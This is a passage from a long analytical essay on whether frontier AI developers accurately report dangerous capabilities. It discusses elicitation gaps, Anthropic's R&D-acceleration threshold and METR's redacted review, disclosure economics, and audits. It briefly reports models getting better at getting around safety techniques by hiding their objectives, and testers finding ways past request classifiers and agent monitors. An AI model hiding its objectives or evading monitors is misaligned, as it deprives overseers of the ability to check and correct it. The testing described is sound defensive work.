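Finally, a developer may withhold results because publishing them would be dangerous. A detailed account of how a model fixed a failed virus experiment could help someone repeat the experiment. Developers also withhold results to protect trade secrets, and readers often can't tell which reason applies.

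### What the 2025 reports left out

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models weren't too dangerous. He concluded that the published results mostly didn't support those claims. The table gives his main examples.

| Model | Developer's claim | What the developer reported |
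|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Close to its "high" biological threshold, but below it | The model matched or beat experts on three of four tests and did well on the other |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | No dangerous ability with biological and similar weapons | Six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | Below its biological threshold | Various scores, mostly without saying what the threshold for each test meant |
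| OpenAI's Deep Research | No dangerous hacking ability | The model solved 70% of professional-level challenges without internet access |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | No dangerous hacking ability | It did better on three simulated networks than an older model that had passed two of them |

Stein-Perlman's usual complaint was that the developer hadn't explained why it considered the model safe despite a strong result, or which result would have changed its mind. DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, but DeepMind didn't give a threshold for them either.

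Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. On some of the AI research tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had already got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. METR's way of running the test therefore raised the score far more than the newer model did. Anthropic noted that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's but didn't explain why. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic's elicitation was poorer but allowed that there might be a good reason for it.

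The number of attempts a model got at each task mattered just as much. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, but got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score with several attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models one attempt at such tasks, although Anthropic had once planned to allow ten. Other developers disclosed less. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and hacking dangers but published no results. Amazon did a little testing of its Nova models and published no results either.

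Stein-Perlman admitted that he had chosen his examples of poor elicitation selectively, because developers published too little for a systematic comparison. Readers who replied to him disagreed about whether the tests understated or overstated the danger. One said that Sonnet 4 could already find unknown flaws in real software, so anyone whose tests missed this was testing badly. Another defended the companies' high thresholds because the tests didn't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model might beat experts in a test and still be of little use in a real project. If that is right, the scores exaggerated the danger, and the companies' conclusions were reasonable even though they didn't explain them.

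Practice has improved in some ways. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview covers expert testing and trials of how much the model helps people with virology, which are closer to real misuse than a multiple-choice test. OpenAI slowed Astra because it couldn't rule out a danger, treating missing evidence as a reason for caution, which is nearly the opposite of what Stein-Perlman had criticised.

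The newer problem is that models are becoming too capable for the tests. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It thought the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time and information to be confident. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Once a model passes nearly every test, its developer has to rely more on judgement and can more easily judge in its own favour.

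### How much faster was Anthropic's research?

The essay *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as requiring "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". It is hard to tell whether a model has passed this threshold, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion in May, mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests, but found the report's evidence inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and crude answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before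 replacing researchers completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

By August, the main question had become how much AI could speed up research without fully automating it. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, and that AI made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. Anthropic also said it was less confident than before because its best tests no longer registered improvements.

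METR later read the private version of the same report. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. In the public version, Anthropic wrote "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

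How much the public wording left out depends on how uncertain the estimate was. If the best estimate is 1.97, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, and the best guess was really 1.8, the chance falls to 25%. Either chance would be large enough to mention in a public statement about a safety threshold.

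In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it by the time METR published its findings in November (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

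| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, public report | Less than twice as fast |
| August | Anthropic, private report | Just below twice as fast, plausibly more |
| 2 November | Anthropic, amended prospectus | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | About twice as fast in October; threshold plausibly crossed by mid-July |
| 10 November | Anthropic, further amendment | Threshold met |

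In the last of these statements, Anthropic said it had relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy allows this because the threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. So Anthropic announced it had met the threshold without saying its August report had been wrong. But if the same rule applied in August, an estimate just below 2 and a rising trend were already good reasons to expect a doubling soon.

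### What METR saw and couldn't publish

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. They didn't ask to use the unreleased models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

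Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the restriction to well-specified tasks. A model can improve quickly at tasks with a clear answer but more slowly at deciding which experiment to run.

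METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but called this figure substantially uncertain. On a simple count, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times the old one, which is less than a doubling. But AI was already helping researchers during the earlier period. If that help had made them 15% faster, the speedup from AI relative to research before AI would be 1.8 × 1.15, or about 2.1. METR's main figures are therefore consistent with Anthropic being either above or below its own threshold in October.

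Staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the chips to run it.

The public can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder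 who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason is plausible, given how much developers spend on dead ends. METR was also free to publish its main conclusions, which were less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own August report. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to hide the danger, it would have had more reason to suppress the conclusions than the details. Anthropic had more power over an earlier METR review of its misalignment risks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic could have vetoed the work entirely but didn't redact anything. But that review drew only on Anthropic's internal report, so it probably contained fewer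 secrets.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should know how developers divide their computing, and gives figures for Anthropic. METR had planned to check how much of the company's computing went to safety and how much to improving its models, but Anthropic dropped the check halfway through the visit, before METR had reached a conclusion. This decision is harder to explain by trade secrets alone. There may have been a practical reason, but outsiders now have only the company's word for a number that affects its reputation.

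### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Anthropic wrote that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because they had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

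Mowshowitz read the same document and thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In his view, it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Anthropic wrote 69,800 words on risks, about 30% of the filing, but Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objected that it described them as possible costs to its shareholders. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills.

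These readings conflict less than they seem to, because each writer judges the prospectus by a different standard. Nolan compares it with the prospectuses of ordinary companies, Mowshowitz with the dangers that Anthropic's staff discuss, and Chakravorti with the harm AI might do to people who aren't investors.

Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The warning that AI "could pose" existential risks is consistent with that, but it would also be true if the chance were one in a thousand. An investor who read only the warning might form a far lower estimate than his. But his figure covers all AI, not just Anthropic's, and lawyers seldom put a personal guess into a prospectus.

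Investors also had reasons to welcome some of the dangerous abilities. Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves AI, so faster research would please shareholders even as it worried regulators. The cautious wording in August is therefore harder to explain as a way to raise the share price, since a company that wanted only to impress investors would have rounded 1.97 up.

### Was it dishonesty, wishful thinking or error?

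Measurement errors are the easiest of these to establish, because the developer sometimes corrects them. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* describes an unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The company then raised an earlier estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". Anthropic (2026) also corrected an error that had made its models look more dangerous. Two weeks after publishing the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it changed the stated alignment risk from "low" to "very low" because the summary didn't match the detailed section.

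A developer's mistakes can help show whether motives played a part, because honest mistakes should make a model look safer about as often as they make it look more dangerous. If a developer made eight independent, honest mistakes, the chance that all eight would make its models look safer is about 1 in 256. The recorded mistakes at Anthropic include both kinds and are too few for such a test. They also aren't a random sample, since a company may look harder for errors that make it look bad.

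Wishful judgement is harder to detect because everyone involved may be sincere. Suppose a test has a 50% chance of raising an alarm about a borderline model. Staff accept every reassuring result but repeat the test after every alarm, in case something went wrong. If they report a danger only when the second test also raises an alarm, the chance that they report one falls to 25%, even though each repeat seemed like good practice. Records of which results staff rechecked would reveal the bias, but developers rarely publish them.

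To show that a developer deliberately understated a model's danger, outsiders would need evidence that it believed one thing and told the public another. The August report is the closest case. Anthropic wrote privately that it had plausibly passed a factor of 2, but publicly wrote only that it hadn't. The public version left out an important doubt, but that doesn't show an intention to mislead, because Anthropic's central estimate was below 2 and the company gave METR the private report and let it publish the contrast. In September, Amodei also named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern, which would be odd if Anthropic were trying to hide that role.

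Wishful judgement explains the August wording at least as well as deceit does. The drafts could show which it was, for instance if someone had changed "about 2" to "not yet 2" after asking what crossing the threshold would require. There is even less evidence about the 2025 reports. Weak elicitation made the models look safer, but a company hurrying towards a launch may not want to commit the expert time and computing that good elicitation takes, so a low score could come from haste as easily as from a wish to deceive.

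## What does a public warning tell rivals?

When a developer publishes a warning about its model, companies that need to protect themselves learn about the danger, but rival developers may also learn how advanced its research is and hurry to catch up. This gives the developer a reason to stay silent even when a warning would help people. Economists have studied similar choices since the early 1980s, mostly by looking at what companies tell customers and investors.

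### Why silence should look bad

In theory, a company should find it hard to hide bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but may say nothing. If a box held three apples, the seller could say "at least three" and charge more, so a buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty. A buyer who hears "at least six" should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

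In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can show or conceal several pieces of data. Buyers view anything he conceals with "extreme skepticism" and assume it is very unfavourable, so he conceals nothing. Economists call this unravelling. The company with the best news discloses it, which gives the company with the next best news a reason to disclose too, and so on until only the company with the worst news has nothing to gain by disclosing it.

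By this logic, readers should assume the worst about a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities and doesn't publish the results, as Meta did with Llama 4. Developers still withhold results, so some of the theory's assumptions must fail in practice. Milgrom assumes that buyers can tell when the salesman is hiding something, but the public rarely knows which tests a developer ran. Grossman assumes that anyone can check a claim for free, which is true of a claim about the number of apples but not of a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. *Silence is Safest* (2018) adds that a company may say nothing because it doesn't know what its audience wants to hear. For instance, a high score on a hacking test could please a security company and alarm a regulator.

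### When disclosure is costly or helps a rival

In 1983, the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling stops early if disclosure costs something. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) gives an example, restated here in dollars. Companies are worth anything from $0 to $100 million, with every value equally likely, and proving the value costs $10 million. Companies worth less than $20 million then stay silent, and investors value each of them at the average, $10 million. A company worth exactly $20 million ends up with $10 million whether or not it discloses. Silence still lowers investors' estimate of a company's value, but no longer to zero. If proof costs $50 million or more, nobody discloses anything.

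The harm can also come from a competitor. In *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) considers the loss from giving away valuable private information arguably the most compelling reason to stay silent. In Wagenhofer's 1990 model, which Suijs also describes, a rival acts against a company if it believes the company is valuable enough.

Suppose disclosure is free, but a rival attacks any company that it thinks is worth at least $70 million, and an attack costs the company $50 million. One stable outcome of this invented example looks like this:

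| True value | What the company does | What it is worth to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Under $40 million | Stays silent | $40 million |
| $40–70 million | Discloses | Its true value |
| $70–90 million | Stays silent | $40 million |
| Over $90 million | Discloses and accepts the attack | Its true value minus $50 million |

A company worth $80 million would have only $30 million left after disclosing, so it prefers to stay silent like the weak companies. The rival can't tell the silent companies apart and leaves them all alone. Full disclosure is also stable here, because investors who expect it will assume the worst about any company that says nothing. But Suijs shows that it stops being stable if disclosing has any cost.

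A developer that stays silent may therefore be withholding good news as well as bad. The discovery of a dangerous ability is both kinds of news, since the ability threatens the public but also suggests that the developer's research is going well.

### A warning with two audiences

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, applies these ideas to AI. The model has four steps:

1. A laboratory tests its AI and learns privately whether it has proof of a dangerous ability. It also knows how advanced its own research is.
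2. If it has proof, it decides whether to publish a warning. It can't fake the proof, and the warning doesn't directly reveal how advanced the laboratory is.
3. If it warns, defenders protect themselves, for instance by repairing software.
4. A rival sees the warning or the silence, and either keeps to its schedule or speeds up, for instance by starting a training run early.

A public warning confirms to a rival that the danger is real, which makes rushing riskier for the rival too. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning also suggests that the laboratory that issued it is ahead and that catching up is worth more.

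The table defines the main quantities and gives values for a worked example. The unit doesn't matter, but it could be tens of millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a laboratory with a dangerous finding is advanced | 0.6 |
| u | How likely the rival must think it is that the sender is advanced before speeding up pays | 0.5 |
| b | The laboratory's reward for warning, including any subsidy and its benefit from fewer accidents | 2, then 3 |
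| K | What the laboratory loses if the rival speeds up | 2 if advanced, 1 if not |
| k | Cost of preparing the warning, such as outside checks and removing details that attackers could use | 0 to 6, all equally likely |
| x | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | To be calculated |

The value of u could come from the rival's gains and losses. The rival loses 3 by speeding up, plus another 2 in expected harm once it knows the danger is real. It gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise, so speeding up is worthwhile only if the chance that the laboratory is advanced is above 50%.

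A laboratory with proof of danger warns if the reward is larger than the cost of preparing the warning and the expected loss to the rival:

*b > k + K × x*

Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have a larger lead to lose. Suppose the reward is 2, the rival speeds up half the time, and preparing the warning costs 1.25. An advanced laboratory would lose 0.25 by warning, while a less advanced one with the same evidence would gain 0.25.

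Roughly the reverse happens with investors. Heinle, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Signaling Long-Term Information Using Short-Term Forecasts* that a company's short-term earnings forecasts also reveal its long-term prospects, which gives competitors time to erode its advantage. Even so, according to Ding, companies with better prospects are keener to publish forecasts in that setting. Investors reward good prospects, whereas defenders benefit from a warning no matter how advanced the laboratory is.

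### What a bigger reward does

The rival takes into account that advanced laboratories are more reluctant to warn. If it never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often and 60% of warnings would come from advanced ones, so the rival would benefit from speeding up. If it always sped up, an advanced laboratory would gain 2 and lose 2 by warning, so only the other kind would warn and the rival would have no reason to speed up.

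The stable outcome lies in between, where exactly half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories and the rival gains nothing by changing its behaviour. Because preparation costs are spread evenly from 0 to 6, the share of advanced laboratories that warn is (b − 2x) ÷ 6, and the share of the others is (b − x) ÷ 6. Equal numbers of warnings come from each group when:

*0.6 × (b − 2x) = 0.4 × (b − x)*

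This gives x = b ÷ 4. The table shows what happens when a subsidy raises the reward from 2 to 3.

| | Reward of 2 | Reward of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn about a dangerous finding | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Other laboratories that warn about one | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Chance that the sender of a warning is advanced | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 50% | 75% |
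| Dangerous findings that lead to a warning and a faster rival | 10% | 22.5% |

The larger reward produces 1.5 times as many warnings, but the rival speeds up 2.25 times as often. An official who checked only the published warnings would see more of them, all true and from the same mix of laboratories, and might conclude that the subsidy had no effect on the race.

### Do warnings prevent accidents?

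Suppose defenders respond to a warning by lowering the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival that speeds up in response raises it by 4. If the rival speeds up with probability *x*, a warning changes the risk by *4x − 3* points on average, so it reduces the risk as long as *x* is below 75%.

An accident would also harm the laboratory. If the laboratory would lose 25 in an accident, the 3-point reduction is worth 0.75 to it, and any larger reward has to come from outside. The table shows the effect of different rewards in the worked example.

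| Total reward | Part from outside | Dangerous findings with a warning | Rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk per dangerous finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.5% | 19% | −0.17 points |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 15% | 37.5% | −0.23 points |
| 2 | 1.25 | 20% | 50% | −0.20 points |
| 3 | 2.25 | 30% | 75% | 0 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 35% | 87.5% | +0.18 points |

A small subsidy makes accidents less likely by bringing out warnings that laboratories would otherwise withhold, but a large one makes accidents more likely because the rival speeds up too often. In Ding's numerical example, the best subsidy roughly doubles the reduction in accident risk from warnings, but only from 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, against a starting risk of 3.6%. If the laboratory already stands to lose enough from an accident, the best subsidy is zero.

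In Ding's model, voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident if the laboratory gets no outside reward for giving them. The laboratory pays for the warning and loses some of its lead, and its only benefit is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. It therefore warns only if it expects the defenders' response to prevent more accidents than a faster rival would cause.

Real developers may not meet this condition. Publicity counts as an outside reward, and Anthropic got a lot of it from announcing Mythos Preview. The guarantee can also fail if a warning protects the developer's own customers while a faster rival endangers other people.

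When the reward is no larger than 1, a second outcome is possible, in which nobody warns. Each laboratory stays silent because it expects its rival to read any warning as proof of a big advance. Ding considers this outcome less plausible, because less advanced laboratories have the most to gain by issuing a warning, and a rival that understood this wouldn't react to one.

### Would a confidential report be safer?

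A laboratory could instead warn defenders in confidence, so that the rival learns nothing. Suppose the reward in the worked example is 2 and the laboratory can choose between a public warning and a confidential report. The report reaches fewer defenders and lowers the risk by 2 points instead of 3, so it is worth 1.75 to the laboratory.

An advanced laboratory then prefers the confidential report if it expects to lose more than 0.25 to the rival after a public warning. It loses 2 if the rival speeds up, so it reports confidentially when the chance of that is above 12.5%. If the rival sped up more often than this, only less advanced laboratories would still warn publicly, and the rival would have no reason to speed up in response to them. The rival therefore can't speed up after more than 12.5% of public warnings.

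| | Public warnings only | Both options |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous findings reported to defenders | 20% | 30% |
| Rival speeds up after a public warning | 50% | 12.5% |
| Chance that the sender of a public warning is advanced | 50% | 50% |
| Change in accident risk per dangerous finding | −0.20 points | −0.73 points |

Only a sixth of the reports are confidential, but the option to report confidentially makes public warnings safer too. It also limits the damage from a large subsidy. If both kinds of report earn the same subsidy, raising it doesn't make public reports any more attractive relative to confidential ones, so the rival doesn't speed up more often.

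In this example, forcing laboratories to publish every dangerous finding would be worse than relying on voluntary warnings. The rival would know that 60% of the findings came from advanced laboratories, so it would always speed up, and each finding would raise the risk by 1 point. Compulsory confidential reports would lower the risk by 2 points. The comparison depends on the invented figures, and publication would look much better if defenders could prevent more than 4 points of risk.

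Ding assumes that confidential reports never reach the rival. This is optimistic, because news of Mythos Preview leaked, and the defenders who most need a warning may work for a rival, as Google's defenders did in Project Glasswing.

Secrecy can also make it harder for developers to agree on a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that a company is more tempted to break such an agreement the longer its progress stays hidden, because it can build a larger lead before its rivals respond. A confidential report about danger may therefore work better if rivals can learn about progress another way.

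### Which assumptions matter most?

In Ding's model, the rival has to guess how advanced the laboratory is. In April, Anthropic published much more information than that rival has, including how often Mythos Preview could write working exploits. If a warning in the worked example revealed that the laboratory was advanced, the rival would always speed up, and no advanced laboratory would warn for a reward of 2. Anthropic did warn, so in the model's terms it either expected a larger reward or thought that faster rivals would harm it less than the example assumes.

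The effect of a warning also depends on the size of the lead. Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up. If it couldn't, a sign of progress would discourage it, and advanced laboratories would have more reason to warn than less advanced ones. A lead that large seems unlikely among frontier developers at present, since their models overtake each other within months.

The model also includes only one rival, so it may understate how much one warning can speed up a whole industry in which several rivals react to each other. Ding does consider what happens if the cost of speeding up varies between competitors, for instance because some have spare chips. A larger subsidy then slightly raises the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories, but it still makes a competitor more likely to speed up after each warning.

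Ding's calculation also leaves out attackers, although a public notice can help them find a flaw as much as a patch can. Landolt and colleagues argue that this matters less as AI makes flaws easier to find, because attackers will find them with or without a notice. For now, a detailed warning could still do some harm.

Models of this kind have often produced different results under different assumptions. In *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, Darrough (1993) compared companies that compete on quantity with those that compete on price, and Verrecchia cites the paper as evidence of how much such details matter. Ding's result that a bigger reward brings both more warnings and a faster rival holds for many patterns of preparation costs, not just evenly spread ones. But nobody has measured what a real developer gains from a warning or loses to a faster rival.

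### When nobody can check the warning

If warnings need no proof, a laboratory with nothing to report can send one to collect the reward. Suppose one test in five finds a danger, and the reward is 2, of which 1.25 is a subsidy anyone can claim. About 21% of the laboratories without a dangerous finding would then warn, and about 70% of all warnings would be false. If only a tenth of those laboratories are advanced, the rival would put the chance that a sender is advanced at about 24% and keep to its schedule. But defenders who took every warning seriously would waste most of their effort and probably soon start ignoring warnings.

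Companies can sometimes be more honest with investors when competitors are listening too. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)* (Raghunandan, 2015) describes a 1994 model in which a company wants to look strong to investors and weak to a competitor that might enter its market. If it exaggerates its strength, investors pay more, but the competitor is also more likely to enter. That risk makes the company's claims more believable, although it still doesn't reveal everything it knows.

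This helps AI developers less if a faster rival hurts advanced laboratories most, as Ding assumes. Suppose that investors would pay 1.5 more for a laboratory that claimed to be advanced, and that the rival would certainly speed up if it believed the claim. An advanced laboratory would lose 2 from the faster rival, so it would keep quiet. A less advanced one would lose only 1, so it would falsely claim to be advanced, and investors would have no reason to believe the claim.

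A developer that expects to make many announcements has more reason to be accurate, since people may stop believing it after a false one. Ding's model covers a single warning and leaves out this incentive.

### Have warnings sped up real rivals?

According to Ding, OpenAI expanded its programme giving approved users access to its models for cybersecurity work on 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The programme had existed since February, so OpenAI may have planned the expansion before the announcement. Ding cautions that public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. They also can't show how much OpenAI inferred from the warning and how much it learned from Anthropic's published test results.

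In the other episode, the reaction was faster and clearer, but it was to a rumour of progress rather than a warning. OpenAI says it started a focused effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing that someone else had made a breakthrough. A mathematical problem is also much easier to start at short notice than a large training run.

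To find out whether a warning had sped up a rival, researchers would need to know the rival's existing plans, including when it meant to train and release its next model. They would also have to distinguish a push for stronger AI from a defensive response. OpenAI's expansion in April could have been purely defensive, since it gave more security workers access to its tools. If so, it may have made an accident less likely.

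## What could make developers' claims and release decisions more trustworthy?

Developers mostly test their own models, set their own thresholds and decide what to publish. Outsiders often can't verify what a developer says, may not know which models it uses internally, and have little power to delay a release. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. An auditor could confirm every claim in a system card, for example, and still have no power to delay the release.

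### What outside testers need

An independent test measures what a model can do, or how well its safeguards work, without relying on the developer's results. How much testers can find depends on their access. If they use the same app as the public and the model refuses a request, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards are blocking it. To measure the ability, they need a version without safeguards, and the tools and number of attempts a determined attacker would have. For a model used only inside the company, they also need to know what staff use it for and how the company monitors it.

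Testers with this kind of access have found faults that developers missed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers try non-public versions of the classifiers that screen users' requests. The testers found ways around the classifiers, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment, the first to cover several companies.

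Even with full access, testers can't prove that a safeguard always works. If they try to get past it *n* times and fail every time, they can be about 95% confident only that the true success rate is below:

*3 ÷ n*

After 300 failed attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 1%. If users made 100,000 similar attempts, up to 1,000 might succeed. This estimate assumes attackers are no better than the testers, so a skilled attacker could succeed more often.

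Testers also need the right to publish what they find. METR couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative at Anthropic. In nearly all these cases, the developer chose whether to give testers access, so a company that dislikes one report can refuse access the next time.

### Auditors under the White House accord

An audit checks whether a company did what it said it would do. In September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised audits in an accord they signed with President Trump. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company will have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives all the reports.

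The auditor's task is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". That could catch a failure such as the eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, but not a control that works as intended and is still too weak. The accord also doesn't clearly commit the companies to publishing the auditors' findings.

The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for the controls, so an auditor could start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. Nobody has set a date for finishing the audits. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", so a company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment but no legal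 penalty.

### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois passed the first American law that requires such audits. From 1 January 2028, a developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

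The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version printed before the governor signed it, gives the auditor unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. This protects secrets but makes the auditor's conclusions hard for others to check.

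The auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, a limit that *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) also describes. A company that weakens its framework therefore makes the audit easier to pass. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, an auditor could have checked whether it published the change and its reasons, but not whether the new policy was safe enough.

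Yearly audits are also infrequent compared with model releases. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for 127 days, and at that pace a company would go through nearly three main models between audits.

Few people have the skills for this work, and the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to train more, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. New York may add a similar requirement. A bill introduced in May would have third parties verify that developers follow the state's rules, but it was still in committee (Smith Moses, 2026).

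### Who should choose the auditor?

In Illinois, the developer both chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer, expects to keep the contract for five more years, and finds a serious failure. If it reports the failure, it has a 40% chance of losing the contract, an expected loss of $2 million. If it keeps quiet, it has a 10% chance of being found out and losing $10 million through lawsuits and lost clients, an expected loss of $1 million. The auditor can therefore expect to be $1 million better off by keeping quiet, even though its fee doesn't depend on the result.

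A public body could remove much of this incentive by choosing the auditor and paying it from a fund that all developers contribute to. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives good evidence for this from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment, the researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit. A judgement about a model's danger would be harder to recheck than a pollution reading, so the effect on AI audits might be smaller.

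### False statements to the public and to investors

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models. This covers statements that exaggerate the risk as well as those that understate it. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Because both conditions must hold, a developer could still break the law by making a false claim it sincerely believed on the basis of a careless test.

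The rule would be hard to apply. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic said its research was "not yet" twice as fast. A critic could call that wording misleading because it left out the company's private doubts, but the company could argue that it was reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty.

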